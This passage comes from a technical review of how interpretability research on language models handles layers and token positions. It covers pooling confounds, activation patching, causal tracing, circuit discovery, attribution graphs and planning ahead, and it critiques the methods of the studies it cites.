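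In Qwen2.5-7B the result was +2.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues then calculated it separately for each type of token the model had to predict.

| Type of token to predict | Share in GSM8K | Share in Wikitext | Result for this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 8.1% | 2.5% | +0.518 |
| Content word | 37.4% | 49.2% | −0.008 |
| Number | 22.5% | 6.7% | −0.018 |
| Punctuation | 8.6% | 13.2% | −0.098 |
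| Function word | 23.4% | 28.4% | −0.026 |

Of the five results, only the one for whitespace is positive. Their total weighted by the GSM8K shares is +0.021, close to the pooled figure. With the Wikitext shares it is −0.012, and with whitespace removed it is −0.025. The sign of the supposed mathematics effect therefore depends on how often the texts contain a space as a separate token, as in "The answer is 9", where the tokenizer splits off the space before the number.

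The whitespace result comes from the late layers and, again, not from damage to early layers. Disturbing the late layers made Qwen predict a space at 70 per cent of all positions in GSM8K, up from 9 per cent. Across the three models that Li and colleagues analysed in full, this raised accuracy on spaces in GSM8K from about 2 per cent to between 79 and 95 per cent. Because accuracy rose, the late damage on maths was strongly negative, and subtracting it made the whole result positive. In Qwen, the late layers contributed +0.619 to the whitespace result and the early layers −0.101.

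Repeating the analysis on other models didn't expose the error because every model was tested on the same two sets of text. Whitespace made up roughly three times as large a share of GSM8K as of Wikitext under all three tokenizers. The pooled result was also positive in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and excluding whitespace made it negative in both. Testing more models on the same texts would have made the conclusion look more secure without making it more likely to be true.

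Li and colleagues propose reporting the mix of target tokens, recording each target along with whether the model predicted it correctly, and recalculating the effect for each token type and for a mix shared by both sets of text. If a positive effect remains, they propose separating the targets that the undisturbed model predicts correctly from those it gets wrong. Disturbance mostly removes correct predictions, so the set of texts that starts with more of them can lose more. With a different disturbance and ordinary next-token prediction, content words showed a small positive effect of 0.009 to 0.015 in five models, but after this split, no model's effect was distinguishable from zero.

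Li and colleagues also offer a screen that needs only the tokenizer. It rates a pair of text collections as high risk if they differ enough in their share of whitespace, average token length and mix of token types. On three new pairs, all nine results fell in the predicted range. However, Li and colleagues had set those ranges after seeing earlier results, and describe the test as exploratory.

The size of the whitespace effect depends heavily on an unusual set-up. The model predicted the next token, but the main test compared this prediction with the token three places ahead. When the disturbance blended in states from another text instead of an average, the effect three places ahead almost vanished. The example shows that a few per cent of the positions can determine the sign of a result, but because the effect is so sensitive to the set-up, it can't be used to estimate how many published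 claims about depth are wrong.

These errors are more likely to affect scores that pool over whole answers than studies that track one fixed answer, such as "Paris" in the France prompt. For example, the Deep-Thinking Ratio could differ between two answers only because one contains more spaces or punctuation marks, which were among the most common late-settling tokens in the smaller reasoning models.

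### Reducing a prompt to one vector per layer

Many depth-wise methods need one vector per layer, but the France prompt has ten states at each layer. Before comparing layers, researchers usually use the state at the last position, average over all positions, or select a few.

The last position is the natural choice for studying how a model predicts the next token, but studying it alone leaves out computation at other positions. It may show only the arrival of information that the model worked out at an earlier position, as with Michael Jordan's sport.

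The mean includes all positions but doesn't show what each one contributed. If the state at position 6 moves by (1, 0) between two layers and the state at position 10 moves by (−1, 0), their mean doesn't move. The mean can also mostly reflect one long state. If nine states have length 1 and the tenth has length 50, the mean will point close to the direction of the tenth. The mean also combines a state that reflects only "What" with one that can reflect the whole question. Pandey and colleagues measured most of their turning angles on paths of such means.

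Selecting positions avoids much of this mixing but requires knowing which positions matter. A standard test is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers chose five positions by hand: the three names, the token after the first "John", and the final "to". This works for a well-studied sentence, but in a new task researchers might keep the name that the model copies and drop the neighbouring tokens that the copying also depends on.

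Researchers can test a selection of positions before relying on it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows how Pythia-1B carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural to the position where it predicts the verb. The study leaves out two positions that hold the word "the" only after checking that no relevant attention head moves information from them and that the positions have low estimated effects on the output.

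### Averaging over tokens and over layers

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tried averaging along both axes. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images, asked it to imagine each scene, and let it generate 128 tokens per caption. From the hidden states they made one vector per caption. They calculated how similar each caption was to every other, and compared these similarities with those a vision model produced from the images. The alignment score is high if captions that are close in the language model belong to images that are close in the vision model.

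Wang and colleagues found that averaging the top layer's states over the generated tokens gave better alignment than any single token, with a score of 0.410. Averaging over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. The advantage of averaging over generated tokens disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairing of captions and images, so the smoothing effect of averaging doesn't explain it. They conclude that different generated tokens carry complementary information about the scene.

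Averaging over layers did about as well as the best single layer, but no better. The experiment measures how well a vector represents a caption, not which states the model used to produce its answer, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the model's computation is spread over positions and that its layers are mostly redundant.

The two can differ partly because a top-layer state already contains all the updates from the layers below, so adding lower states to the average largely repeats what is there. Averaging over layers would therefore add little even if the layers had built the entire representation of the scene. Hidden-state vectors also get longer with depth in most models, so an average over layers mostly reflects the top ones unless the vectors are rescaled first.

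The token average doesn't isolate the effect of position either, because each of the 128 tokens passed through every layer and the gain from averaging includes the work done in those layers. Wang and colleagues also note that the model can't continue its text from the average, probably because the average lies outside the range of states that occur during generation. They recommend it for examining the model's internal state, and the evidence for that use is good.

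### Keeping pairs of positions

One alternative to averaging is to record how every position relates to every other at each layer. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, does this with token covariance maps. Let H be the table of hidden states at one layer, with a row for each of T positions and a column for each of D components. Subtracting the average row gives H̃, and the map is

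C = H̃ H̃^T / D

For the France prompt, C is a 10 by 10 table. The entry for positions 6 and 10 is positive if the states at "France" and the final "is" differ from the average state in similar directions, and negative if they differ in opposite directions. A 32-layer model has 32 such tables, so the analysis keeps both depth and position, but the tables no longer show which components of the states the positions share.

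A simpler method uses only the spectrum of the hidden states, meaning how much they vary along each of their main directions. Eliasof summarises the spectrum by its effective rank, the measure that Fernando and Guitchounts applied to products of Jacobians. If both methods subtract the same average, the eigenvalues of C are the squared singular values of H̃, divided by D, so the map's spectrum adds no information to the spectrum of the hidden states.

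Unlike the spectrum, the map shows which positions have opposed states. Suppose the states at three positions are (2, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, 0). The spectrum has one nonzero value, and the map shows that positions 1 and 3 are opposed. If we swap the last two states, the spectrum stays the same, but the map now shows that positions 1 and 2 are opposed.

Eliasof applied both methods to 14 models and 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 19,880 prompt-model combinations. The effective rank typically fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. In the upper layers, the maps showed links between the question and the options, and among the options. For 97 per cent of prompts, the minimum found from the plain spectrum was within one sampled depth of the minimum found from the map, so a map isn't needed to find it.

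To test what the map adds, Eliasof changed one answer option in each of 960 prompts and picked the option whose part of the map changed most. This method identified the edited option 83.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 31.3 per cent of the time, and a spectrum without positions can do no better than that. Two similar tables of position pairs did slightly better than the map, at 85.8 and 86.7 per cent. But the task is easy for any method that keeps positions, because the causal mask ensures that the hidden states of the two prompts first differ at the first edited token. The result confirms that the maps retain location, but it doesn't show that they reveal anything hard to find by other means.

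Eliasof interprets the pattern as compression followed by comparison of the options. The compression doesn't seem specific to choosing, since a neutral instruction to inspect the same options produced almost the same compressed layers. The comparison has better support, because when Eliasof replaced the options with placeholders of similar length, the compression remained but the later links became weaker. However, a map is symmetric, so it has the same value for "France" to "is" as for "is" to "France", although only the first direction can carry information.

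### Circuits that ignore positions

Averaging can also distort causal analyses. A circuit is a small part of a model's network of computations that is enough to perform a particular task. Its components, such as attention heads and MLPs, are connected by edges. *Edge attribution patching*, introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), applies attribution patching to every edge and keeps those with the largest estimated effects. Researchers commonly add up each edge's effects over all positions before ranking the edges.

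*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that come from adding an edge's effects across positions. An edge with an effect of +8 at position 6 and −8 at position 10 totals zero, so the circuit omits it. Another edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten positions totals 10 and outranks an edge with a single effect of 9, even if that one effect matters most.

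Both errors have been measured in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Allowing effects at different positions to cancel changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent. Ranking edges by their total effect instead of their largest effect changed 17.5 per cent. For comparison, rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by less than 4 per cent.

Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which run through the queries, keys and values of attention heads. To score the key at "France" for a head at the final "is", PEAP would take that key from a run on another prompt, such as the one about Peru, and recalculate the head's output z. If z* is the new output and M the score of interest, such as the lead of "Paris" over another answer, the estimated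 effect is

(z* − z) · ∂M/∂z

PEAP calculates the change inside the head exactly, including the softmax, but uses a derivative to approximate how that change would affect the layers above. It therefore shares the main weakness of ordinary attribution patching.

Position-specific scores are hard to average over prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues solve this with schemas, which divide every prompt into labelled spans in the same order. For example, the subject span would contain "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt. A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt, and the results are best when the model is also given information about which tokens most affect the output.

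When GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence like the one about the war with a later year, circuits with positions matched the full model about as well as circuits without them, using orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high agreement with the full model at much smaller sizes on the Mary and John task, in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama. Some of this reduction comes from the design, because a circuit without positions has to include each chosen edge at every position, even where it doesn't matter.

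Schemas partly reintroduce the original problem, because PEAP adds up the scores within each span. In the years task, one automatically generated schema put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When the circuits were small, the one from this schema was less faithful to the model than those from schemas that separated the first two digits from the last two. Schemas also require the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat prompts that mention Mary first and prompts that mention John first as separate datasets.

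Scores can cancel across examples as well as positions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses PEAP to study how models rate texts, a task that may require comparing two separate passages. Its pairs of prompts run in both directions, so an edge that raises the rating in one pair may lower it in another. The paper corrects the signs before adding the scores.

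### Position-wise findings from a single layer

The reverse error is to compare positions at one layer and apply the result to the whole model. At layer 8 of the France prompt, only the state at position 6 may contain anything specific to France. At layer 24, the final "is" may contain it too. A researcher could conclude from layer 8 that the model keeps information about the country at one position, or from layer 24 that it spreads this information across the prompt, but either conclusion would be correct only for the layer studied.

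Wang and colleagues compare prompt tokens with generated tokens at the final layer, where prompt tokens score 0.184 and generated tokens score 0.410. But in the same model, prompt tokens aligned best at intermediate layers, while generated tokens did well at late ones. Using the final layer therefore favours generated tokens, and a fairer comparison would take each kind at its own best layer. Generated tokens might still score higher, but probably by less.

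Testing only a few layers can wrongly suggest that one layer is special. Eliasof first disturbed the hidden states at the layer of lowest effective rank and at the layers three below and three above it. The disturbance at the lowest-rank layer did the most harm to the later links between answer options. A fuller test covered every layer from six below that layer to six above. The damage peaked within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 combinations of model, dataset and disturbance strength, and the largest effects often came at later layers. Eliasof therefore attributes the effect to a region of the network rather than a single layer.

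Sampling too few layers can also obscure where that region is. Most of the maps used five depths, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the way up, so they could not show a minimum between 0 and 25 per cent. With nine depths, the minimum in Qwen2.5-7B was at about 11 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Eliasof's summary that the compression is in the middle layers.

Different layers can also use information from different positions for the same prediction. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the layer 15 heads that carry information early in training take it almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, the main channel is a head in layer 13, which draws on both the subject and the preposition after it. The positions that matter can therefore depend on the stage of training as well as the layer.

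Searching all the layers and reporting the one with the strongest effect creates another bias. If 32 layers had no real effect and their measurements varied independently, the highest measurement would still average about two standard deviations above zero. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which usually reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another. When the claim concerns the whole model, reporting the comparison at every layer is better still.

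## Following a computation through layers and positions together

To find out how "France" at position 6 leads to the prediction "Paris" at position 10, we need to know which positions the model uses and at which layers. Activation patching can test this separately for each state in the grid.

### Restoring one state at a time

Take the France prompt as the clean prompt, and a copy with "Peru" in place of "France" as the corrupted one. The experiment has four steps:

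1. Run the clean prompt, store all 320 hidden states and record the probability of "Paris".
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the probability of "Paris", which should now be much lower.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the state at one position and layer with the stored clean one. The remaining layers then run as usual.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other state in the grid.

The recovery at each state is

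(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.60 after the restoration, the restoration recovers 0.58 of the 0.88 that was lost, or about 66 per cent.

Some of the results follow from the architecture. The states at positions 1 to 5 are the same in both runs, so restoring any of these 160 states changes nothing. Restoring the top state at position 10 always recovers the answer completely, and restoring the top states at positions 6 to 9 never helps. Only the other 155 states are informative. We might find high recovery at "France" in the lower layers and at the final "is" in the upper layers. The layers where high recovery shifts from one position to the other would then show roughly where in the network the information moves between them.

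Restoring a clean state tests whether that state is enough to bring the answer back. Researchers can also put a "Peru" state into the clean run, which tests whether the answer depends on the state it replaces. The two tests can give different results. Suppose positions 7 and 9 both hold a copy of the country, and the final position can use either. Restoring one copy would recover "Paris", but corrupting only one would leave the answer unchanged because the other remains. With only the second test, we would wrongly conclude that neither position matters.

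### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made influential early use of this method, which they called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and corrupted them by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct word by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. The other effective states were in the top layers at the last position of the prompt, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. Meng and colleagues called the two regions the early site and the late site.

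They also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the late site. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. On this account, the model looks up the capital at position 6 in the France prompt.

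To test this, they changed the weights of a single middle-layer MLP so that the model would give a new answer about a subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

This seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where tracing had located them. If so, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At most layers, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero, and at layer 6, the usual layer for edits, it was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

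However, edits were on average more than 96 per cent successful at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The poor result at the last layer may account for much of the 94.7 per cent. Because edits work at almost any layer, a successful edit is poor evidence about where a fact was stored. The study doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where information passes during a run, and Hase and colleagues still consider it a reasonable method for that purpose.

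Patching can also show that different information takes different routes. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which could continue with "old" (figurative) or "angry" (literal). Replacing layer 1's attention output at the idiom with an average lowered the probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. From about layer 4 upward, the same replacement had little effect. The figurative meaning then reached the last position mainly through the word "because", while the literal meaning reached it more directly. Averaging over positions would have mixed the two routes.

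### A question that takes two steps

The France prompt requires one fact, but "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two. The model has to work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six Llama and Pythia models answer questions like this. They call John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions, the bridge entity. To exclude guesses, they dropped questions that a model still answered correctly when part of the prompt was removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

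Biran and colleagues decoded the states with Patchscopes, a readout that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model describe what it represents. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can find John Lennon in the state at "Imagine", even though the next token there is "is". The test was generous because they inserted each state at every layer, sampled three descriptions each time, and counted a success if any of them named the right entity.

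They then compared questions that the models answered correctly with questions that the models got wrong despite giving both facts correctly when asked for each separately. These layer numbers are averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Event | Position | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Lennon first decodable | "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information first detected on its way | From "Imagine" to the final "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
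| Yoko Ono first decodable | Final "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the answer was correct, the steps happened in the expected order. The model identified the performer at one position, information moved to the last position, and the spouse appeared there a few layers later. When the answer was wrong, information left the "Imagine" position at about layer 7, but John Lennon only became decodable there at about layer 12. The model may have passed information on before it had finished identifying the performer.

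This pattern did not hold in every model. For wrong answers, the bridge entity appeared later than for correct ones in four of the six models, and information moved earlier in five. The way Biran and colleagues detected the movement may explain part of the difference in its timing. One of their methods blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last position in seven layers at a time. For correct answers, they counted a block if it made the answer wrong, but for wrong answers they counted any change in the text, which is easier to cause.

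A depth-wise analysis of the final "is" would have shown Yoko Ono appearing at about layer 14, but not the earlier step at "Imagine". A position-wise analysis at layer 9 would have found John Lennon at "Imagine", but couldn't have shown whether this was early enough. The proposed failure depends on when something happens at one position relative to another, so we can only see it by examining layers and positions together.

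### Sending a late state back down

If information about John Lennon reaches the last position only in a late layer, the layers that could have looked up his spouse may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They copied the state at one position from a higher layer and inserted it at the same position in a lower layer of a second run, so that it went through the layers in between a second time.

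Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, so some successes could be luck. A useful control would make the same number of random changes to the states and count how often the right answer appears. Nobody could achieve these rates in practice either, because choosing the best pair requires knowing the answer.

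The pattern among the successes is more persuasive. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last position worked best when it moved states from upper layers to lower ones. At the end of the song's name, the best source states came from lower layers, where the model usually identifies the performer. Inserting a state near the top almost never helped. We would expect this if the extra layers cause the improvement, but a change near the bottom also passes through more layers that could alter the answer for other reasons.

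### Models that return late states to the bottom

The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues built lifts the limit on where later positions can use a late result, by feeding the top state back in at the next position. If h is the top state at position t − 1 and e is the embedding of the token at position t, the new input at position t is

W_H h ⊙ sigmoid(W_G e)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component. The sigmoid gives numbers between 0 and 1, so the token controls how much of each component of the earlier state gets through.

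This makes training harder, because the model now has to finish each position before starting the next. Wang and colleagues avoid most of the delay by training normally on about 75 per cent of batches. On the rest, they run the model over the whole text two or three times, and each run after the first uses the top states from the previous one.

Their models, with one billion parameters and up to 400 billion training tokens, matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. After instruction tuning, one version trained on 400 billion tokens solved 70.7 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems with feedback and 68.1 per cent without it. A standard model solved 68.4 per cent after training on the same number of tokens and 70.1 per cent after a trillion. The repeated runs multiplied the training computation by 1.28 to 1.5, so the advantage per unit of computation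 is smaller than the advantage per token.

These results show that a model can learn to make good use of late-layer states fed into its bottom layer, but not that ordinary models fail because they lack this feedback. The benchmarks don't separate questions where a result was computed in too late a layer from other questions. An ordinary model can also write "John Lennon" as part of its answer and then use all its layers again to find the spouse. If the model has to answer the two-step question immediately, feedback during generation comes too late to help. The model would need a second run over the prompt, in which the top state at "Imagine" could enter the bottom layer at "is".

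A task that requires many sequential steps tests the limit more cleanly. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) trained two-layer models to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. A standard model solved up to six steps but did no better than chance at 12 or more, even with eight times the usual training. Their model, which feeds back its probabilities for the most likely next tokens instead of a hidden state, solved all lengths up to 12 steps, although its feedback during training came from the standard model, which failed at 12. It still failed on sequences longer than those in training.

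Tirosh and colleagues found that, in language models of 135 million to one billion parameters, feedback beat standard training on the same number of tokens and did at least as well with the same amount of computation. Limited depth therefore does constrain models on tasks with enough sequential steps, but it is unclear how often ordinary prompts reach that limit.

### Graphs of features at each layer and position

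Activation patching can show that the state at "Imagine" matters, but not which part of it. Attribution graphs go further by dividing the computation into features, each at a particular layer and position. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce MLP outputs instead of hidden states. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all higher ones.

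The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors that the features leave. The edges show how strongly one node directly affects another. If a feature contributes to a single layer, the edge from feature s to feature t is

a_s · (d_s^T J e_t)

Here a_s is the activity of the source feature, d_s is the direction it writes, and e_t is the direction the target responds to. J is the Jacobian from the source's layer and position to the target's, with the attention weights and normalisation held fixed. It leaves out paths through the MLPs because the features replace them. If a feature contributes to several layers, the method adds up the effects. The edges into a feature then sum to its total input, so edges of 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2 give an input of 1.3.

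In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph linked "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also contained a shortcut that skipped the Texas features. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because they made it in Claude itself and not only in the graph.

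### What the graphs leave out

The features don't reproduce the model exactly, so the graphs include error nodes for the difference. These nodes affect others, but the graph doesn't show what causes them. In one example, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. When a prompt with scrambled spelling asked for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

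Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed a state, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancy grew considerably over later layers.

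The graphs also treat attention weights as given, so they show what attention carried from one position to another but not why the model attended there. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features on the correct option, but not how it recognised that option as correct.

The graphs can also misrepresent depth. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model whose computation is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step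 computations, and the penalty for activating many features can encourage this. A short path in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model used few layers.

People make many of the choices behind a published graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm first removes the less influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then name the features and group them by hand. Lindsey and colleagues chose their names and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which reduces the risk of fitting the story to the results. But they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are the successes. (According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, groups including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind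 have since worked with Anthropic on replications and extensions.)

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the best-known case from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

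Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, steering worked at the line break but not at the other positions they tried.

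A depth-wise analysis of the position before "rabbit" would find the word there but wouldn't show that the model had chosen it earlier. A position-wise comparison at a suitable layer might find the word at the line break, but wouldn't show whether the model used it.

The finding may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their transcoder lacked the right features. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple classifier predicted the coming rhyme from states at the end of the first line, and did so more accurately in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on the information at that position, although the other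 models apparently had it there too.

### Computation done for later positions

The rhyme raises the broader question of why a model computes what it does at each position. Looking up the capital at "France" hardly helps to predict the question mark that follows, so the model might do this only to help at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

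Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because it adjusts the computation at position 6 to reduce errors at position 6 and at every later position. Wu and colleagues trained a "myopic" GPT-2 by adjusting the computation at position 6 only to reduce errors at position 6. Later positions could still use the states at position 6.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
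| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without any pre-caching. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the next token, using the ordinary model's states for all earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy at the current position to help later ones.

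Models do learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. In an artificial task, the model needed a sum of ten values that were hard to compute all at once but easy to compute one position at a time. The ordinary model computed each value in advance and solved the task almost perfectly, while the myopic model did little better than always answering zero.

Pre-caching also seemed to matter more in larger language models, up to Pythia 2.8B. However, those experiments started from ordinarily trained models, so part of the gap could come from disrupting what they had learned. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation.

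Newer tests suggest that the answer depends on the task. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) rated features in Gemma 2 by how strongly they appeared to be pre-cached. The highly rated features contributed less than others to linear predictions of tokens up to five places further ahead. The paper considers this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a feature can be useful later without predicting a particular word. For example, a stored fact about France may matter only if a question about it comes up later in the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on two artificial tasks, following a grammar and finding a path. Before the first output token, the models' states mainly carried information about the next few tokens in the grammar task, but also about much later tokens in the path task. Rhyming is closer to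 finding a path, since a poor choice early in the line can make a good ending impossible.

### The price of keeping both axes

Testing every state in the France prompt takes at most 320 extra runs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in an 80-layer model has 80,000 states and about 3.2 billion pairs of states, so researchers can't test every interaction directly. With so many comparisons, some large effects will appear by chance. Some researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once to get a stronger effect, but this makes the results less precise about depth. Hase and colleagues used windows of five layers by default.

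The corrupted prompt also determines what an experiment can find. Replacing "France" with "Peru" reveals states that distinguish the two countries, but not states the model uses to recognise that the question is about a country, because those states may be similar in both runs. Adding noise to "France" can reveal both kinds, but it gives the model embeddings it never received in training.

Most results also describe one prompt or a set of very similar ones. Meng and colleagues could average across 1,000 statements because every statement had a subject whose last token could be lined up with the others. Position-aware circuit discovery lines up prompts by labelled spans in a similar way, but an open-ended conversation has no such fixed parts. Attribution graphs treat each prompt separately, so positions don't have to be lined up, but someone has to check whether a mechanism found in one graph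 recurs elsewhere.

Even for a single task, there may be several good explanations. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for separate sets of connections that could each complete the Mary and John sentences. They found two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that had only 96 in common. Each was 100 per cent accurate with all other connections switched off. Because the search penalised overlap, the result shows that different explanations can exist, but not that a typical search would find them.

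Chen and colleagues also removed each set and ran the rest of the model. After they removed the first, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, although 93 per cent of the second set remained. Either the 7 per cent that the sets shared was indispensable, or the other remaining connections interfered. If they interfered, a set of connections could do the task perfectly on its own even though the whole model does it differently.
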